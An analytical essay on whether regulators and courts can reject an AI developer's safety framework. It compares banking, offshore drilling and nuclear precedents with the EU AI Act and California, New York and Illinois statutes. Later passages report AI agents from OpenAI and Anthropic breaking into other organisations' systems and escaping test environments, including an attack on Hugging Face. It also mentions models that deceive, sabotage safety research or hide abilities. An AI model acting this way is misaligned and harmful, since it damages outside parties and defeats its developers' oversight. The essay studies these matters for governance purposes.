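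The agencies could restrict Wells Fargo because the bank had not shown it could fail safely. They did not have to show that it was likely to fail. An AI regulator with the same power could restrict a developer for an unconvincing safety case without first proving that the model was dangerous.

Some critics thought the agencies had been too patient. AFR (2016), a coalition that campaigns for stricter financial regulation, complained that the five banks still had not shown, more than five years after Dodd-Frank, that they could go bankrupt without unacceptable costs to the public. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, said the regulators should be more open about how they judged the plans. None of the eight banks has failed since, so nobody knows whether the repaired plans would work.

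### Why the Federal Reserve gave up most of its qualitative objections

The Federal Reserve had a similar power over capital plans, in which large banks set out each year how they would pay dividends and still survive a severe recession. It could object on quantitative grounds if a bank's capital fell below a fixed minimum in a simulated crisis. It could also object on qualitative grounds if the bank's own methods for finding and measuring its risks were unreliable, even if it had enough capital.

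Citigroup failed in this second way in March 2014. Its capital stayed above the minimum, but the Federal Reserve doubted its ability to project losses in important parts of its global business and thought its internal crisis scenarios did not reflect the full range of its activities. Citigroup had to drop a planned $6.4 billion share buyback and a planned increase in its quarterly dividend from one cent to five cents. The American arms of Deutsche Bank and Santander also received qualitative objections, in Santander's case three years in a row.

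Banks complained that they could not tell in advance what would count as good enough. In 2016 the Government Accountability Office criticised the Federal Reserve for disclosing too little about how it made these judgements, and in 2017 the Treasury recommended that it stop objecting to banks' plans on qualitative grounds alone. The Federal Reserve exempted smaller and less complex banks from such objections in 2017 and most of the others in 2019, but kept the power to object for a time for a few firms that were newer to the exercise. It said that banks had become much better at capital planning and that its ordinary supervision could deal with the remaining weaknesses.

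The Federal Reserve kept examining the banks' methods but mostly gave up the power to publicly block dividends because of flaws in those methods. Perhaps the objections had achieved their purpose. But the banks' complaint would apply equally to an AI regulator that rejected safety cases without explaining what a good one looks like.

### A nuclear store without a licence

The German case is the closest to AI misuse because it concerned deliberate attacks. To license a store for spent nuclear fuel, the authority must find that the store has the necessary protection against interference by third parties. German rules contain radiation doses for planning against accidents, but they set no acceptable probability for a terrorist attack, and nobody could reliably calculate the actual probability.

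In 2003, Germany's Federal Office for Radiation Protection licensed a facility beside the Brunsbüttel reactor to store up to 80 casks for up to 40 years. A man who lived about six kilometres away sued. He lost in 2007, but the federal administrative court (Bundesverwaltungsgericht, 2008) overturned that judgment and sent the case back.

The judgment by OVG Schleswig (2013), the state's higher administrative court, records his arguments. He said the authority had not properly examined what would happen if terrorists crashed a fully fuelled airliner of the largest type into the store. He also said its study of anti-tank weapons relied on 1992 firing tests and seemed to assume very few attackers and at most two hits. In his view, modern weapons could release up to 10,000 times as much radioactive material as the tests suggested. The authority had given the court a heavily cut version of the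 study, which made its assumptions hard to check.

German judges do not make their own risk assessment in such cases. In a dispute about another store, summarised by Omnilex (2012), a lower court said it could check only whether the authority had enough data and had avoided arbitrary assumptions. Even under this limited review, the court annulled the Brunsbüttel licence in June 2013 because the authority had not sufficiently investigated and assessed the attack scenarios, according to a paper of the Schleswig-Holsteinischer Landtag, the state parliament. In January 2015 the federal court refused permission to appeal and found nothing wrong with the ruling on anti-tank weapons. The ruling became final, but no court had decided how thick the walls should be.

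There was nowhere else to store the casks. That same month, the state's environment ministry ordered the operator to arrange licensed storage without delay and report its progress every quarter. The operator applied for a new licence in November 2015, and later for a five-year transitional licence for up to 20 casks (UVP-Portal, 2020). The store had held nine at the time of the 2013 judgment. The environmental assessment for the new licence, BASE's *Standort-Zwischenlager Brunsbüttel* (2025), is dated September 2025. According to a Bundestag paper, the store was still operating under a supervisory order, without a valid licence, more than ten years after the ruling became final.

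In *Die Aufhebung der Genehmigung für das Zwischenlager Brunsbüttel und die Konsequenzen* (2015), the environmental group BUND demanded new licences and proof of adequate protection for every such store in Germany. But the judgment cancelled only one licence, and the others remained valid. When residents near another store sued to have its licence revoked, a Bavarian court dismissed the claim in April 2024 (Gesetze Bayern, 2024).

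### What made a rejection work

| | What the company must provide | Who can reject it | Immediate effect of a rejection |
|---|---|---|---|
| British workplace duty | A justification if challenged, and a safety case in some industries | A court, or the regulator where a safety case needs acceptance | Liability, or no permission to operate |
| Australian offshore plan | A plan before drilling | NOPSEMA, or a court that cancels its acceptance | No drilling |
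| American living will | A plan at regular intervals | The Federal Reserve and the FDIC, acting together | A deadline, then limits on growth |
| German nuclear store | An application for a licence | The licensing authority, or a court that annuls the licence | No valid licence, but the casks stay |

When companies must submit a plan, a reviewer can find faults before anyone gets hurt, whereas the Coal Board had to justify itself only after a miner had died. Submitted plans also provide evidence, and Tipakalippa could rely on Santos's own description of his people's ties to the sea. EU law now requires very large online platforms to submit assessments of their own risks, for much the same purpose.

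The wording of a regulator's power to refuse a plan determines whether doubt favors the company. NOPSEMA cannot accept a plan unless it is satisfied, so a company cannot drill while the regulator is undecided. A bank's living will stands unless two agencies agree that it is inadequate, so Goldman Sachs and Morgan Stanley avoided rejection when the agencies disagreed. An AI statute could use either rule, and in close cases that choice would probably matter more than the words it used to describe adequate safety.

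The default consequence works best when the company needs permission for something it has not yet done. Stopping Santos from drilling left the gas in the ground, but the fuel at Brunsbüttel still had to be kept somewhere after the licence was annulled. Refusing permission to release an AI model would be like stopping Santos. Once a developer has published the model's weights, a regulator would face the same problem as at Brunsbüttel, because nobody can recall the copies. A model available only through the developer's servers is easier to withdraw, although businesses that depend on it would object.

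Banking regulators had the staff to tell each bank what was wrong with its plan and to check the corrections six months later. An AI regulator would need staff who could do the same with safety cases. But expert staff did not prevent the mistakes in Australia and Germany, where specialist authorities approved the plans and outsiders had to go to court to expose the faults. Both challengers could name a place near their homes or traditional lands that the project might harm, so an AI statute that relied on outsiders to bring challenges would have to say who may sue.

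## Can the European Commission find a framework inadequate?

The European Commission, the EU's executive, can find an AI developer's framework inadequate, but it had not done so by December 2026. This power comes from the AI Act, a 2024 regulation that the Commission enforces through its AI Office. National authorities police most AI products, but the Commission alone supervises the general-purpose models that companies build them on, according to the European Parliamentary Research Service (2026).

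### What a developer has to justify

The strictest duties apply to models with "systemic risk", which means roughly that their unusual abilities could cause large-scale harm in the EU. The Act presumes this risk if training took more than 10^25 arithmetic operations.

Under Article 55, the developer of such a model must test it with state-of-the-art methods, including adversarial attacks. The developer must also assess and mitigate systemic risks that may come from developing, releasing or using the model, report serious incidents, and protect the model against theft and cyberattack. The article does not state how far the developer has to reduce the risk. If any reduction satisfied the duty to "mitigate", as a developer might argue, assessing the risk would be almost pointless, because its size would not affect what the developer had to do.

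The voluntary *Code of Practice* (2025) supplies the detail. Matthias Samwald, Yoshua Bengio and Marietje Schaake chaired the groups that wrote its safety chapter. Developers who sign the code promise to adopt a safety framework and, under Commitment 4, to define and justify their risk acceptance criteria. For most risks, they must set measurable tiers based on what a model can do, much like the capability thresholds in existing frameworks. At least one tier must be one the model has not yet reached. Developers must then explain why using these tiers keeps the risk acceptable, and add a safety margin for problems such as tests that underestimate the model's capabilities. They may go ahead only if they have determined that the risks are acceptable.

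The Code lets a developer rate a risk as "moderate" or "critical" instead of giving a numerical estimate. But the developer has to send the AI Office a report with a "detailed justification" for why the risks are acceptable, normally by the time it releases the model. The report must also list the foreseeable conditions under which the justification would no longer hold. The Commission could use that list to show that a justification had lapsed, without deciding how much risk is too much. For example, a developer might write that its argument depends on test models having no internet access. If a model then got online during a test, the justification would no longer hold.

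Signatories must also reassess their frameworks at least once a year, and sooner if an incident suggests that the risks are no longer acceptable. They must examine whether the framework is adequate and whether they have followed it, so the Code requires a reasons review as well as a compliance review.

Following the Code is not conclusive evidence of compliance with the Act. The Commission could accept that a developer had met every commitment in the Code and still find that it had breached Article 55, although this would be awkward because the Commission endorsed the Code as adequate.

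A developer that doesn't sign the Code of Practice has the same legal duties. Meta refused to sign in July 2025, and xAI signed only the safety chapter. Article 55 requires non-signatories to demonstrate "alternative adequate means of compliance" for the Commission to assess. They can't point to an agreed method, so they have to defend both their method and the result. Official European standards will eventually offer a safer route, because a developer that follows them will be presumed to comply.

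It is less clear whether the Commission could reject the level of risk a developer chooses. Suppose a developer accepted a 1 in 50 yearly chance that its model would help to kill thousands of people, and the rest of its reasoning was sound. Commitment 4 lets the Commission ask why that chance is acceptable. If the developer answered that the benefits are worth it, the Commission would have to decide whether it agreed, and that would be an outcome review. The duty to mitigate gives the Commission some basis for rejecting that level of risk, but it does not set a numerical limit that the Commission could cite.

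### What the Commission must show before it acts

Under *Article 91*, the European Commission can demand a developer's documents and any other information necessary for assessing compliance. It doesn't have to suspect a breach, but it must give its legal basis, its purpose and a deadline.

The European Commission can also test a model itself. *Article 92* allows this if the information the Commission has gathered is not enough to judge compliance, or if it wants to investigate a systemic risk, for instance after an alert from its scientific panel of independent experts. It must first consult a board of national representatives.

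The Commission's procedural rules of July 2026, *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), let its testers ask for the model's weights and for every level of access that the developer's employees have. The Commission can also make the developer switch off logging that would reveal what the testers did.

*Article 93* lets the European Commission request measures to comply with Articles 53 and 54, which mostly concern documentation, copyright and legal representatives. Oddly, it does not mention Article 55, which contains the safety duties. To demand new safeguards, the Commission must first evaluate the model and find "serious and substantiated concern" about a systemic risk. If it found only that a developer's argument was poor, it could not use Article 93 to order a better one.

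The same article lets the Commission restrict, withdraw or recall a model where this is "necessary and appropriate", and does not expressly require an evaluation. It would be strange if a recall needed less evidence than a new filter, so a court would probably require strong evidence that the recall was necessary. The Commission can also negotiate. If a developer offers to add safeguards, the Commission can make the offer binding and close the matter.

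*Article 101* allows the European Commission to fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A developer with a turnover of €10 billion could be fined up to €300 million. The €15 million limit applies only to developers with a turnover below €500 million. To impose a fine, the Commission must show that the developer acted intentionally or negligently.

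| Power | What the Commission needs | Must it find the framework inadequate? |
|---|---|---|
| Request for information | A need to assess compliance | No |
| Evaluation of the model | Insufficient information, or a systemic risk to investigate | No |
| Request for new safeguards | An evaluation that raises serious concern about a systemic risk | No, but it needs evidence of the risk |
| Restriction, withdrawal or recall | Necessity and appropriateness | Not expressly |
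| Fine for breaching Article 55 | An intentional or negligent breach | Yes, if the breach consists of poor risk assessment or mitigation |
| Fine for not cooperating | A misleading answer, a refusal of information or access, or failure to carry out a requested measure | No |

The Commission could therefore fine a developer without judging its framework. Proving that an answer was misleading is much easier than proving that a safety argument is bad, so the first fine may well be for failing to cooperate.

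Before fining a developer, the Commission must send it preliminary findings. The developer then has at least 21 days to reply, in no more than 50 pages plus annexes, and can ask to see the Commission's evidence.

The July rules also let the Commission act before it opens formal proceedings. In an urgent case, it can keep a model off the market on the basis of a prima facie breach, meaning one that appears likely at first sight. A developer might challenge this power because Article 101 authorises the Commission to adopt only "detailed arrangements and procedural safeguards", and blocking a model looks like more than procedure. A similar objection succeeded in September 2025, when the EU's General Court sided with Meta and TikTok over the supervisory fees that large platforms pay. The court found that the Commission had used the wrong type of legal act to set the method for calculating the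 fees, though it did not object to the fees in principle.

### Four months of questions

Enforcement began on 2 August 2026. For models released before August 2025, the Commission has to wait until August 2027, according to PPC Land's *EU draft reveals how Brussels will probe and fine AI model providers*.

The AI Office sent its first requests for information later that month, on 24 August according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, or on 29 August according to Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*. One set covered security, outside testing and the monitoring of models after release. Another went to more than 30 companies that had not published summaries of their training data. Mätzler notes that the requests were titled "Simple request for information". Article 91 obliges model developers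 to answer, although companies may ignore a "simple" request in some other areas of EU law.

The Commission became more forceful after OpenAI's and Anthropic's agents broke into other organisations' systems during tests. On 11 September its spokesman Thomas Regnier told reporters that the Commission could "restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models" in extreme cases (Cornelißen, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*, 2026). The Commission is also building secure environments so that it can test advanced models itself, according to etailment's *EU-Kommission* (2026). On 9 October dpa-AFX reported that the Commission had demanded information from both companies about the attacks (*KI-Angriffe*, 2026).

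The Commission sent OpenAI and Anthropic more questions on 6 November. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, said that both companies had reported incidents as the Act requires, but that the Commission still lacked an overall picture. According to ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026), she added that the Commission had learned of some cases from the press, and that developers sometimes did not know what their agents were doing. If she is right, any framework that relies on the developer noticing dangerous behaviour has a serious gap.

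Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*, reports that the Commission's November questions covered not only the incidents but also how the companies had changed their risk assessments and safety practices, and whether new models are becoming harder to monitor. A reviewer who judges the companies' reasons would need those answers. Uuk also describes an open letter from several campaign groups, two members of the European Parliament and a number of researchers, urging the EU to use all its powers, up to fines and removal from the market. The signatories complained that the most demanding duties depend on what developers declare about themselves, and wanted the EU to be able to check those declarations.

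In December, Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* reported, citing unnamed sources, that the Commission planned to open formal proceedings against both companies that month or in January. The Commission confirmed only that it had sent requests and was assessing the replies. Opening proceedings would not be a finding against either company.

The companies have a serious argument that the Act doesn't apply. Its definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they reach the market, and the agents were under test when they attacked. *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026) reports that lawyers dispute whether the Act applies at all. According to Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI*, a Commission official answered that the rules don't apply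 during testing, but do apply once a model escapes the test environment and affects the EU market.

That answer is hard to reconcile with the definition, because breaking into a company's computers is not the same as offering a product for sale. The Commission has a better argument if the developer later releases the model. Article 55 covers risks from a model's development, so the developer would then have to explain what went wrong in testing and why it no longer matters. If the model stays inside the company, the Commission may well lose because of the exclusion.

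### How the Commission took apart Temu's risk assessment

The Commission has more experience with the Digital Services Act, which requires very large online platforms to assess and reduce the systemic risks of their services. That law doesn't set a numerical limit on those risks either.

The online marketplace Temu produced its first assessment in 2024. After complaints from European consumer groups, the Commission opened proceedings that October, and in July 2025 it reached the preliminary view that the assessment was inaccurate. It fined Temu €200 million on 28 May 2026. According to The Brussels Times' *EU fines Temu €200m as mystery tests reveal unsafe baby toys*, Temu had relied on general information about online shopping instead of evidence about its own site, such as product tests. It had also failed to properly examine whether its recommendation system and paid influencers might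 spread illegal products.

An AI framework could have these faults too. A developer might cite research on language models in general as evidence that its own filter works, or test a model without the tools that make it dangerous.

To check Temu's estimate of the risk, the Commission had an independent organisation buy products from the site. A very high percentage of the phone chargers failed basic safety tests, and many baby toys contained illegal levels of chemicals or parts a child could choke on. Test purchases from selected categories can't show what share of all Temu's products is illegal, but the Commission also had data from customs and product safety authorities (Jahangir, 2026, *EU Tests Limits of Platform ‘Risk Assessments’ with €200 Million Temu Fine*). Together, this evidence was enough for the Commission to conclude that Temu had underestimated the risk.

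The nearest equivalent for an AI model would be an evaluation in which outside testers attack the developer's safeguards. They could show that a filter fails more often than the developer claimed. But the unsafe chargers were already on sale, and testers could not observe a catastrophe that has never happened. The Commission also had safety standards for each charger and toy, but no comparable standard exists for an AI model's answers.

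Temu called the fine disproportionate and objected that the decision concerned its first assessment, which no longer reflected its systems. AI developers could have stronger grounds for the second objection. The Commission took almost 19 months from opening proceedings to issuing the fine, and a developer may replace both its best model and its framework several times in that period.

Besides being fined, Temu had to submit a plan to fix its assessment. The Commission accepted the plan in October 2026. It includes a risk analysis specific to Temu's platform and "reliable metrics" for whether its safeguards work, according to The Brussels Times' *EU forces Temu to act after €200m fine under European digital law* (2026). Temu has four months to produce an interim assessment.

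Three weeks later the Commission turned from the assessment to the safeguards and preliminarily found that Temu had breached a separate duty to take "reasonable, proportionate and effective measures" against illegal products (European Commission, *Commission preliminarily finds Temu in breach of the Digital Services Act*). This is closer to outcome review, because the Commission has to decide what counts as effective. But part of its case relies on Temu's own statements. Temu had classed toys, electronics and cosmetics as high-risk but did not prioritise them for physical checks (The Brussels Times, *Temu faces monumental fines as EU flags weak safeguards for unsafe products*, 2026).

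The Commission is using similar methods elsewhere. Jahangir notes that the Commission's proceedings against Meta also examine how the company justifies its risk assessments. Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026) reports that in January 2026 the Commission opened an investigation of the social network X over sexualised images made with the AI tool Grok. X's earlier €120 million fine was for breaching transparency rules, so it is a weaker precedent for reviewing a safety framework.

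The Commission can move faster when a company has no risk assessment to defend. In April 2024 TikTok launched an app in France and Spain without first assessing its risks. The app rewarded people for watching videos. The Commission threatened to suspend the rewards, and TikTok withdrew them within days. By August TikTok had made a binding commitment not to bring them back anywhere in the EU.

### How EU judges would check the Commission

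A developer can ask the General Court to annul a decision against it, and the losing side can appeal to the Court of Justice on points of law. The judges decide for themselves what the AI Act means, including whether it covers models under test. But on complex technical questions, they look for a "manifest error of assessment" rather than replace the Commission's view with their own.

Even so, the EU courts examine the Commission's evidence closely. The leading case is *Commission v Tetra Laval* (2005). In 2001, the Commission had blocked Tetra, a maker of drinks cartons, from buying Sidel, a maker of machines for plastic bottles. It feared that Tetra would use its dominance in cartons to win customers for bottling machines too. That prediction depended partly on a forecast that drinks producers would use much more plastic packaging for products such as milk.

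The Court of Justice agreed with the lower court that the Commission had not supported its prediction well enough. Judges must check that the evidence is accurate, reliable and consistent, that it includes everything needed to assess a complex situation, and that it is "capable of substantiating the conclusions drawn from it". The Court thought this scrutiny especially important when a decision depends on a forecast, as most decisions about AI risk would.

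Suppose the Commission's testers got past a weapons filter in 12 of 200 independent attempts, although the developer had claimed that fewer than 1% of attacks succeed. If the claim were true, a test of 200 attempts would produce 12 or more successes about once in a million times. The evidence easily supports a finding that the claim was wrong. To justify a recall, the Commission would also have to show what an attacker could do after getting past the filter and why a lesser measure would not be enough.

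The judges also check whether the Commission had the expertise to decide. In a 1991 case, the Commission had refused to exempt the Technical University of Munich from customs duty on an electron microscope imported from Japan, because its experts believed a European company made an equivalent. The Court of Justice held that the experts needed the technical knowledge to judge this, or advice from people who had it, and that the university should have had a chance to put its case. An AI Office without enough specialists could lose on the same ground. When the Code's drafters finished their work, they recommended expanding the office's safety unit to 100 staff.

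European judges have considered how to regulate a danger that nobody can yet measure. In 1998 the EU banned virginiamycin, an antibiotic that farmers added to animal feed, because it feared the drug would make bacteria resistant to medicines people need. Its manufacturer, Pfizer, argued that nobody had proved this harm. In 2002 what is now the General Court upheld the ban. It held that the authorities may act before the danger is certain and may decide what level of risk is unacceptable to society. But it also held that they need a scientific assessment, cannot act on a purely hypothetical risk, and may not demand zero risk.

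The ruling would help the Commission defend a restriction on an AI model before anyone had been hurt, but it is less helpful for fines. It concerned a ban on a product throughout the EU. A fine punishes one company, so the Commission has to prove the breach, and the company gets the benefit of any doubt.

The EU treaties also require the Commission to give reasons, which must be clear enough for the developer to understand the decision and for judges to review it. The Commission's lawyers generally can't supply missing reasons in court. In *State Farm*, the American road safety agency lost on the same point. EU judges could annul a restriction on a model for poor reasoning or inadequate investigation, as a German court did with the Brunsbüttel nuclear licence, but the Commission may still impose the restriction again on better grounds.

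Judges have more power over fines because Article 101 gives the EU courts "unlimited jurisdiction" to cancel, reduce or increase them. They can therefore replace the Commission's figure with their own, but they cannot redesign the developer's safeguards or choose its acceptable level of risk in the same way. A lawsuit does not automatically suspend the Commission's decision, so a developer facing a recall would have to ask the court for urgent relief.

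### Who else could go to court?

People who think the Commission has been too lenient have few options. To challenge a decision that is not addressed to them, they usually have to show that it concerns them directly and individually. The Court of Justice has read "individually" very strictly since 1963, when it rejected a challenge by Plaumann, a German importer of clementines. The court reasoned that anyone could import clementines, so nothing distinguished Plaumann from other traders.

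This test is harder to pass when a danger threatens everyone. In 2021 the Court of Justice dismissed a case in which families from several countries argued that the EU's climate target was too weak. Each family was affected in its own way, but the judges held that this did not single any of them out. The association of older Swiss women that won in the European Court of Human Rights did not have to pass this test. An ordinary person worried about a dangerous AI model would probably fail the test.

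Companies that build products on another developer's model have a better chance. They can complain to the Commission about breaches of Articles 53 to 55, according to the European Commission's *Complaints channel for downstream providers using general-purpose AI models* (2026). If their complaint leads to proceedings, the Commission must hear them before closing the case. In competition law, a company can go to court if the Commission rejects its complaint, and judges might extend that right to AI. But these companies depend on the model they would be complaining about, so they may prefer to keep quiet.

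The public can't use the Commission's general complaints tool for breaches of the model rules, as Help Net Security's *How to report an AI Act violation in the EU* (2026) explains. Employees and contractors can report a developer anonymously through a separate channel, but doing so does not give them a right to sue.

It would be harder still to challenge the Commission for doing nothing. The EU treaties allow lawsuits over a failure to act only where there was a duty to act, and the AI Act mostly provides that the Commission "may" use its powers. Once the Commission has made a decision, any national government can ask the General Court to annul it without showing that the decision affects that government individually. A government could therefore challenge a decision in which the Commission accepted weak commitments from a developer, even if no member of the public could.

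## Do American AI statutes allow review of adequacy?

American AI statutes mostly require developers to publish a safety framework and follow it. Congress has not passed a counterpart to the EU's AI Act, so the rules come from the states. California acted first with Senate Bill 53 (SB 53), which took effect in January 2026. Governor Gavin Newsom called it a blueprint for other states in his signing statement, according to Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*. New York and Illinois have since passed similar laws.

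SB 53 has no equivalent of the European duty to mitigate systemic risk. A California court that thought a framework was too weak would have to rely on narrower provisions, and it is not obvious how much they cover.

### What SB 53 demands

The main duties apply to companies that have used more than 10^26 arithmetic operations to train a model and whose group had revenue above $500 million in the previous year. According to AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), such a company must "write, implement, comply with, and clearly and conspicuously publish" a framework. The framework must describe how the company approaches ten matters, including its thresholds for dangerous capabilities, its safeguards, its use of outside assessors, the security of its model weights and the risks of using its models internally. The company must also describe how it reviews the "adequacy of mitigations"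 when it decides whether to release a model.

Each time it releases a new model, the company must publish a summary of the catastrophic risk assessments it carried out under the framework and their results. If it makes a material change to the framework, it must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days. It must not make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, its management of that risk or its compliance with the framework.

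A company that breaks these rules faces a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation, depending on severity. For the smallest company required to publish a framework, that is at most 0.2% of yearly revenue. Only the state's Attorney General can sue for the penalty, so a campaign group that spots a breach can complain but can't sue under the Act.

No official approves or rejects a framework. The Office of Emergency Services receives incident reports and summaries of internal risk assessments, but the Act gives it no power to send a framework back. A court therefore has no agency decision on adequacy to examine, unlike in *State Farm*, where the Supreme Court examined an agency's decision on airbags. A judge would first see a framework when the Attorney General sued the developer.

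### Is a thin framework legal?

A hypothetical developer has a two-page framework. Before each release, the company's chief scientist talks to the testing team, and the company releases the model unless she thinks it is more likely than not to help someone kill more than 50 people. The second page covers each of the other required matters in one sentence and states that the company uses no outside assessors. The company follows its release procedure every time.

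There is a good argument that it has complied. The Act requires a description of how the developer "approaches" each matter but does not require the approach to be good. The thresholds are those "used by the large frontier developer", so the developer chooses them. Developers can be punished for missing documents, misleading statements, unreported incidents and departures from the framework, but not for accepting too much risk. The legislature also declared that it intended to create more transparency and that safety would depend partly on developers "taking due care". That wording suggests that the Act deals with transparency and leaves care to the developers or to other law.

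The history supports this reading. In 2024 the legislature passed SB 1047, which would have barred developers from releasing a model that posed an "unreasonable risk" of critical harm. Newsom vetoed it. CalMatters' *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026) describes SB 53 as the compromise that followed, with transparency in place of regulatory control. A judge would hesitate to read SB 1047's "unreasonable risk" test into SB 53, which omits it.

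The Attorney General could answer that two pages are not a framework. The Act defines a framework as documented protocols "to manage, assess, and mitigate catastrophic risks", and a chat with the chief scientist arguably does none of these. The Act also penalizes failure to publish a "compliant document" and tells courts to interpret its provisions liberally to achieve its purposes. One reason the legislature gave for acting was that some developers' voluntary reporting was not "consistent and sufficient". *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026) describes the law's approach as trusting companies to design their own practices while enabling government to verify their claims about risks and how well the practices work. That approach would fail if the document contained nothing to verify.

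The second argument probably succeeds against a framework that omits a required matter or describes it so vaguely that nobody could tell whether the company had complied. The Irish Supreme Court quashed a climate plan for much the same reason. But if the two pages clearly describe a reckless procedure, the first argument is stronger, because the public would know exactly what the company does and the Act contains no standard by which a judge could find it inadequate.

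### Unsupported claims

The ban on misleading statements gives a court more room to examine a developer's reasons. It exempts a good-faith statement only if it was also "reasonable under the circumstances", so an honest belief without reasonable support is not enough.

The developer that claimed fewer than 1% of attacks get past its weapons filter had tested only 60 attacks. All 60 failed, which supports only an upper limit of about 5%. If the Attorney General argued that the claim was misleading, the developer would have to defend it as reasonable, and the judge would have to ask how many attacks the testers tried and whether those attacks resembled real ones. That would be a reasons review, although it would cover only what the developer chose to claim. The judge could penalise the developer for claiming 1% without deciding whether 5% is acceptable.

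The same provision gives developers a reason to draft cautiously. The Attorney General can try to disprove precise claims about safeguards, but has almost nothing to disprove if a developer writes only that it "tests its filters and considers the results". The duty to summarise results at each release limits this tactic, but it applies to assessments conducted under the framework, so a company that promises fewer assessments has fewer results to report.

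### The complaint about GPT-5.3-Codex

The first public dispute about SB 53 concerned whether OpenAI had followed its own rules. In February 2026 OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model. It was the first model OpenAI treated as High in cybersecurity under its Preparedness Framework. OpenAI did so as a precaution, without "definitive evidence" that the model had reached the threshold.

Within days, the Midas Project, a non-profit group that monitors AI companies, alleged that OpenAI had broken the law. *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law* (Nolan, 2026) reports that OpenAI's framework required safeguards to stop models with high cybersecurity risk from acting deceptively, sabotaging safety research or hiding their abilities. The Midas Project said OpenAI did not appear to have put these safeguards in place before release.

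OpenAI replied that the group had misread the framework, but conceded that the wording was "ambiguous". In the safety report released with the model, the company had said the extra safeguards were necessary only when high cyber risk came "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for long periods. It believed the model lacked that ability. Nathan Calvin, a lawyer at the advocacy group Encode, read the same documents and saw no ambiguity.

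A judge would first have to decide what the framework meant. Courts often read an unclear contract against the party that drafted it, and they should arguably treat frameworks the same way, because otherwise a developer would benefit from writing vaguely. OpenAI could reply that a court shouldn't penalise a company for breaking an unclear rule. But OpenAI wrote the rule and could have clarified it before the release, as the Midas Project pointed out.

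The safety report also raises a problem under the Act. OpenAI was free to use the report to explain what the framework had always meant. But if the report narrowed the rule, that was probably a material modification, and OpenAI had to publish an amended framework with a justification within 30 days.

Even on OpenAI's reading, the judge would have to decide whether the model lacked long-range autonomy. OpenAI relied on proxy evaluations and its experts' judgement, and acknowledged that it had no definitive way to measure this ability. The Midas Project answered that an earlier, less advanced OpenAI model had already topped benchmarks for completing tasks autonomously. The judge would have to weigh that evidence to find out whether OpenAI had followed its rule. A compliance review can therefore require a reasons review whenever a safeguard depends on a technical judgement.

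The judge might avoid this by asking only whether OpenAI had carried out the assessment its framework described. That would be easier, but it would let a developer escape a safeguard by running a poor test and believing the result.

The Attorney General's office would neither confirm nor deny an investigation. Tyler Johnston, who founded the Midas Project, called the alleged breach "especially embarrassing" because the law requires so little. A company can adopt whatever plan it likes and change it when necessary, as long as it follows the plan and is honest about it.

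In September the group made new allegations that would be easier to check. In its Frontier Governance Framework, published in May, OpenAI promised to assess each new model for four kinds of danger (cyber offence, weapons of mass destruction, harmful manipulation and loss of control) and give it a risk tier from one to three for each. Forlini (2026) reports in *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases* that OpenAI had published no tiers for the GPT-5.6 preview, GPT-5.6 or GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI said it was confident that it had complied.

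If OpenAI never assigned the tiers, it seems to have departed from its framework. If it assigned them but published no summary, it seems to have left required results out of its release reports. Its best defense is probably that its tests under the Preparedness Framework served the same purpose. That defense is weakest for loss of control, which the Midas Project says the Preparedness Framework doesn't assess.

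The Act doesn't define a single violation, so the maximum penalty would depend on how a court counted violations. Counting one per release would give a maximum of $3 million for three releases, while counting each missing tier separately would give 12 violations and a maximum of $12 million.

SB 53 was less useful after OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in July. *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026) reports that the state considered the attack below the threshold for mandatory reporting. Loss of control counts as a critical safety incident only if it causes death or injury. Deception by a model counts only if the model subverts its developer's controls in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk, and tests designed to provoke such deception are exempt. In November, the Attorney General sued OpenAI over the attack, but he alleged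 public nuisance and unfair competition, according to CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*.

### New York drops its limit on risk

New York came closest to letting a court decide whether a model is too dangerous. The version of its RAISE Act that the legislature passed in June 2025 barred large developers from deploying a frontier model if doing so would create "an unreasonable risk of critical harm". Critical harm meant at least 100 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage. Developers also had to record their tests in enough detail for outsiders to repeat them.

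This was a test for outcome review, so even a careful developer would have had to defend the remaining risk itself, perhaps by citing the model's benefits or the cost of further safeguards. American courts make similar judgements in negligence cases without a numerical standard. Critics of such tests object that a developer can't know in advance what a judge will find unreasonable. This objection is stronger for a danger that has never materialised than for car brakes, where courts can compare decades of accidents.

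Governor Kathy Hochul signed the bill that December on condition that the legislature amend it. The final version, which applies from January 2027, replaces the ban with duties modelled on SB 53. It also cuts the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million for a first violation and from $30 million to $3 million for later ones. Developers must report safety incidents within 72 hours, whereas California normally allows 15 days. A new office in the state's Department of Financial Services oversees developers. New York therefore allows compliance review and, like California, some review of the claims developers make, but the final version does not allow a court to forbid a release because the risk is unreasonable.

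AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) defends the approach of all three states. It argues that mandatory transparency is the right starting point because the technology changes faster than detailed rules can. A legislature that had fixed its demands in 2024 might now be requiring uninformative tests. But a flexible standard such as "unreasonable risk" doesn't go out of date in that way, so the argument counts more against detailed technical rules than against the standard New York dropped.

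### Illinois adds auditors

Unlike the other two laws, Illinois's SB 315 requires a yearly audit by an outside body from 2028. Under SB 53, the Attorney General usually has to learn of a breach from published documents, a whistleblower or a campaign group. The Midas Project could see that OpenAI had published no risk tiers, but it couldn't see whether anyone inside the company had assigned them, which an auditor with access to internal records could check.

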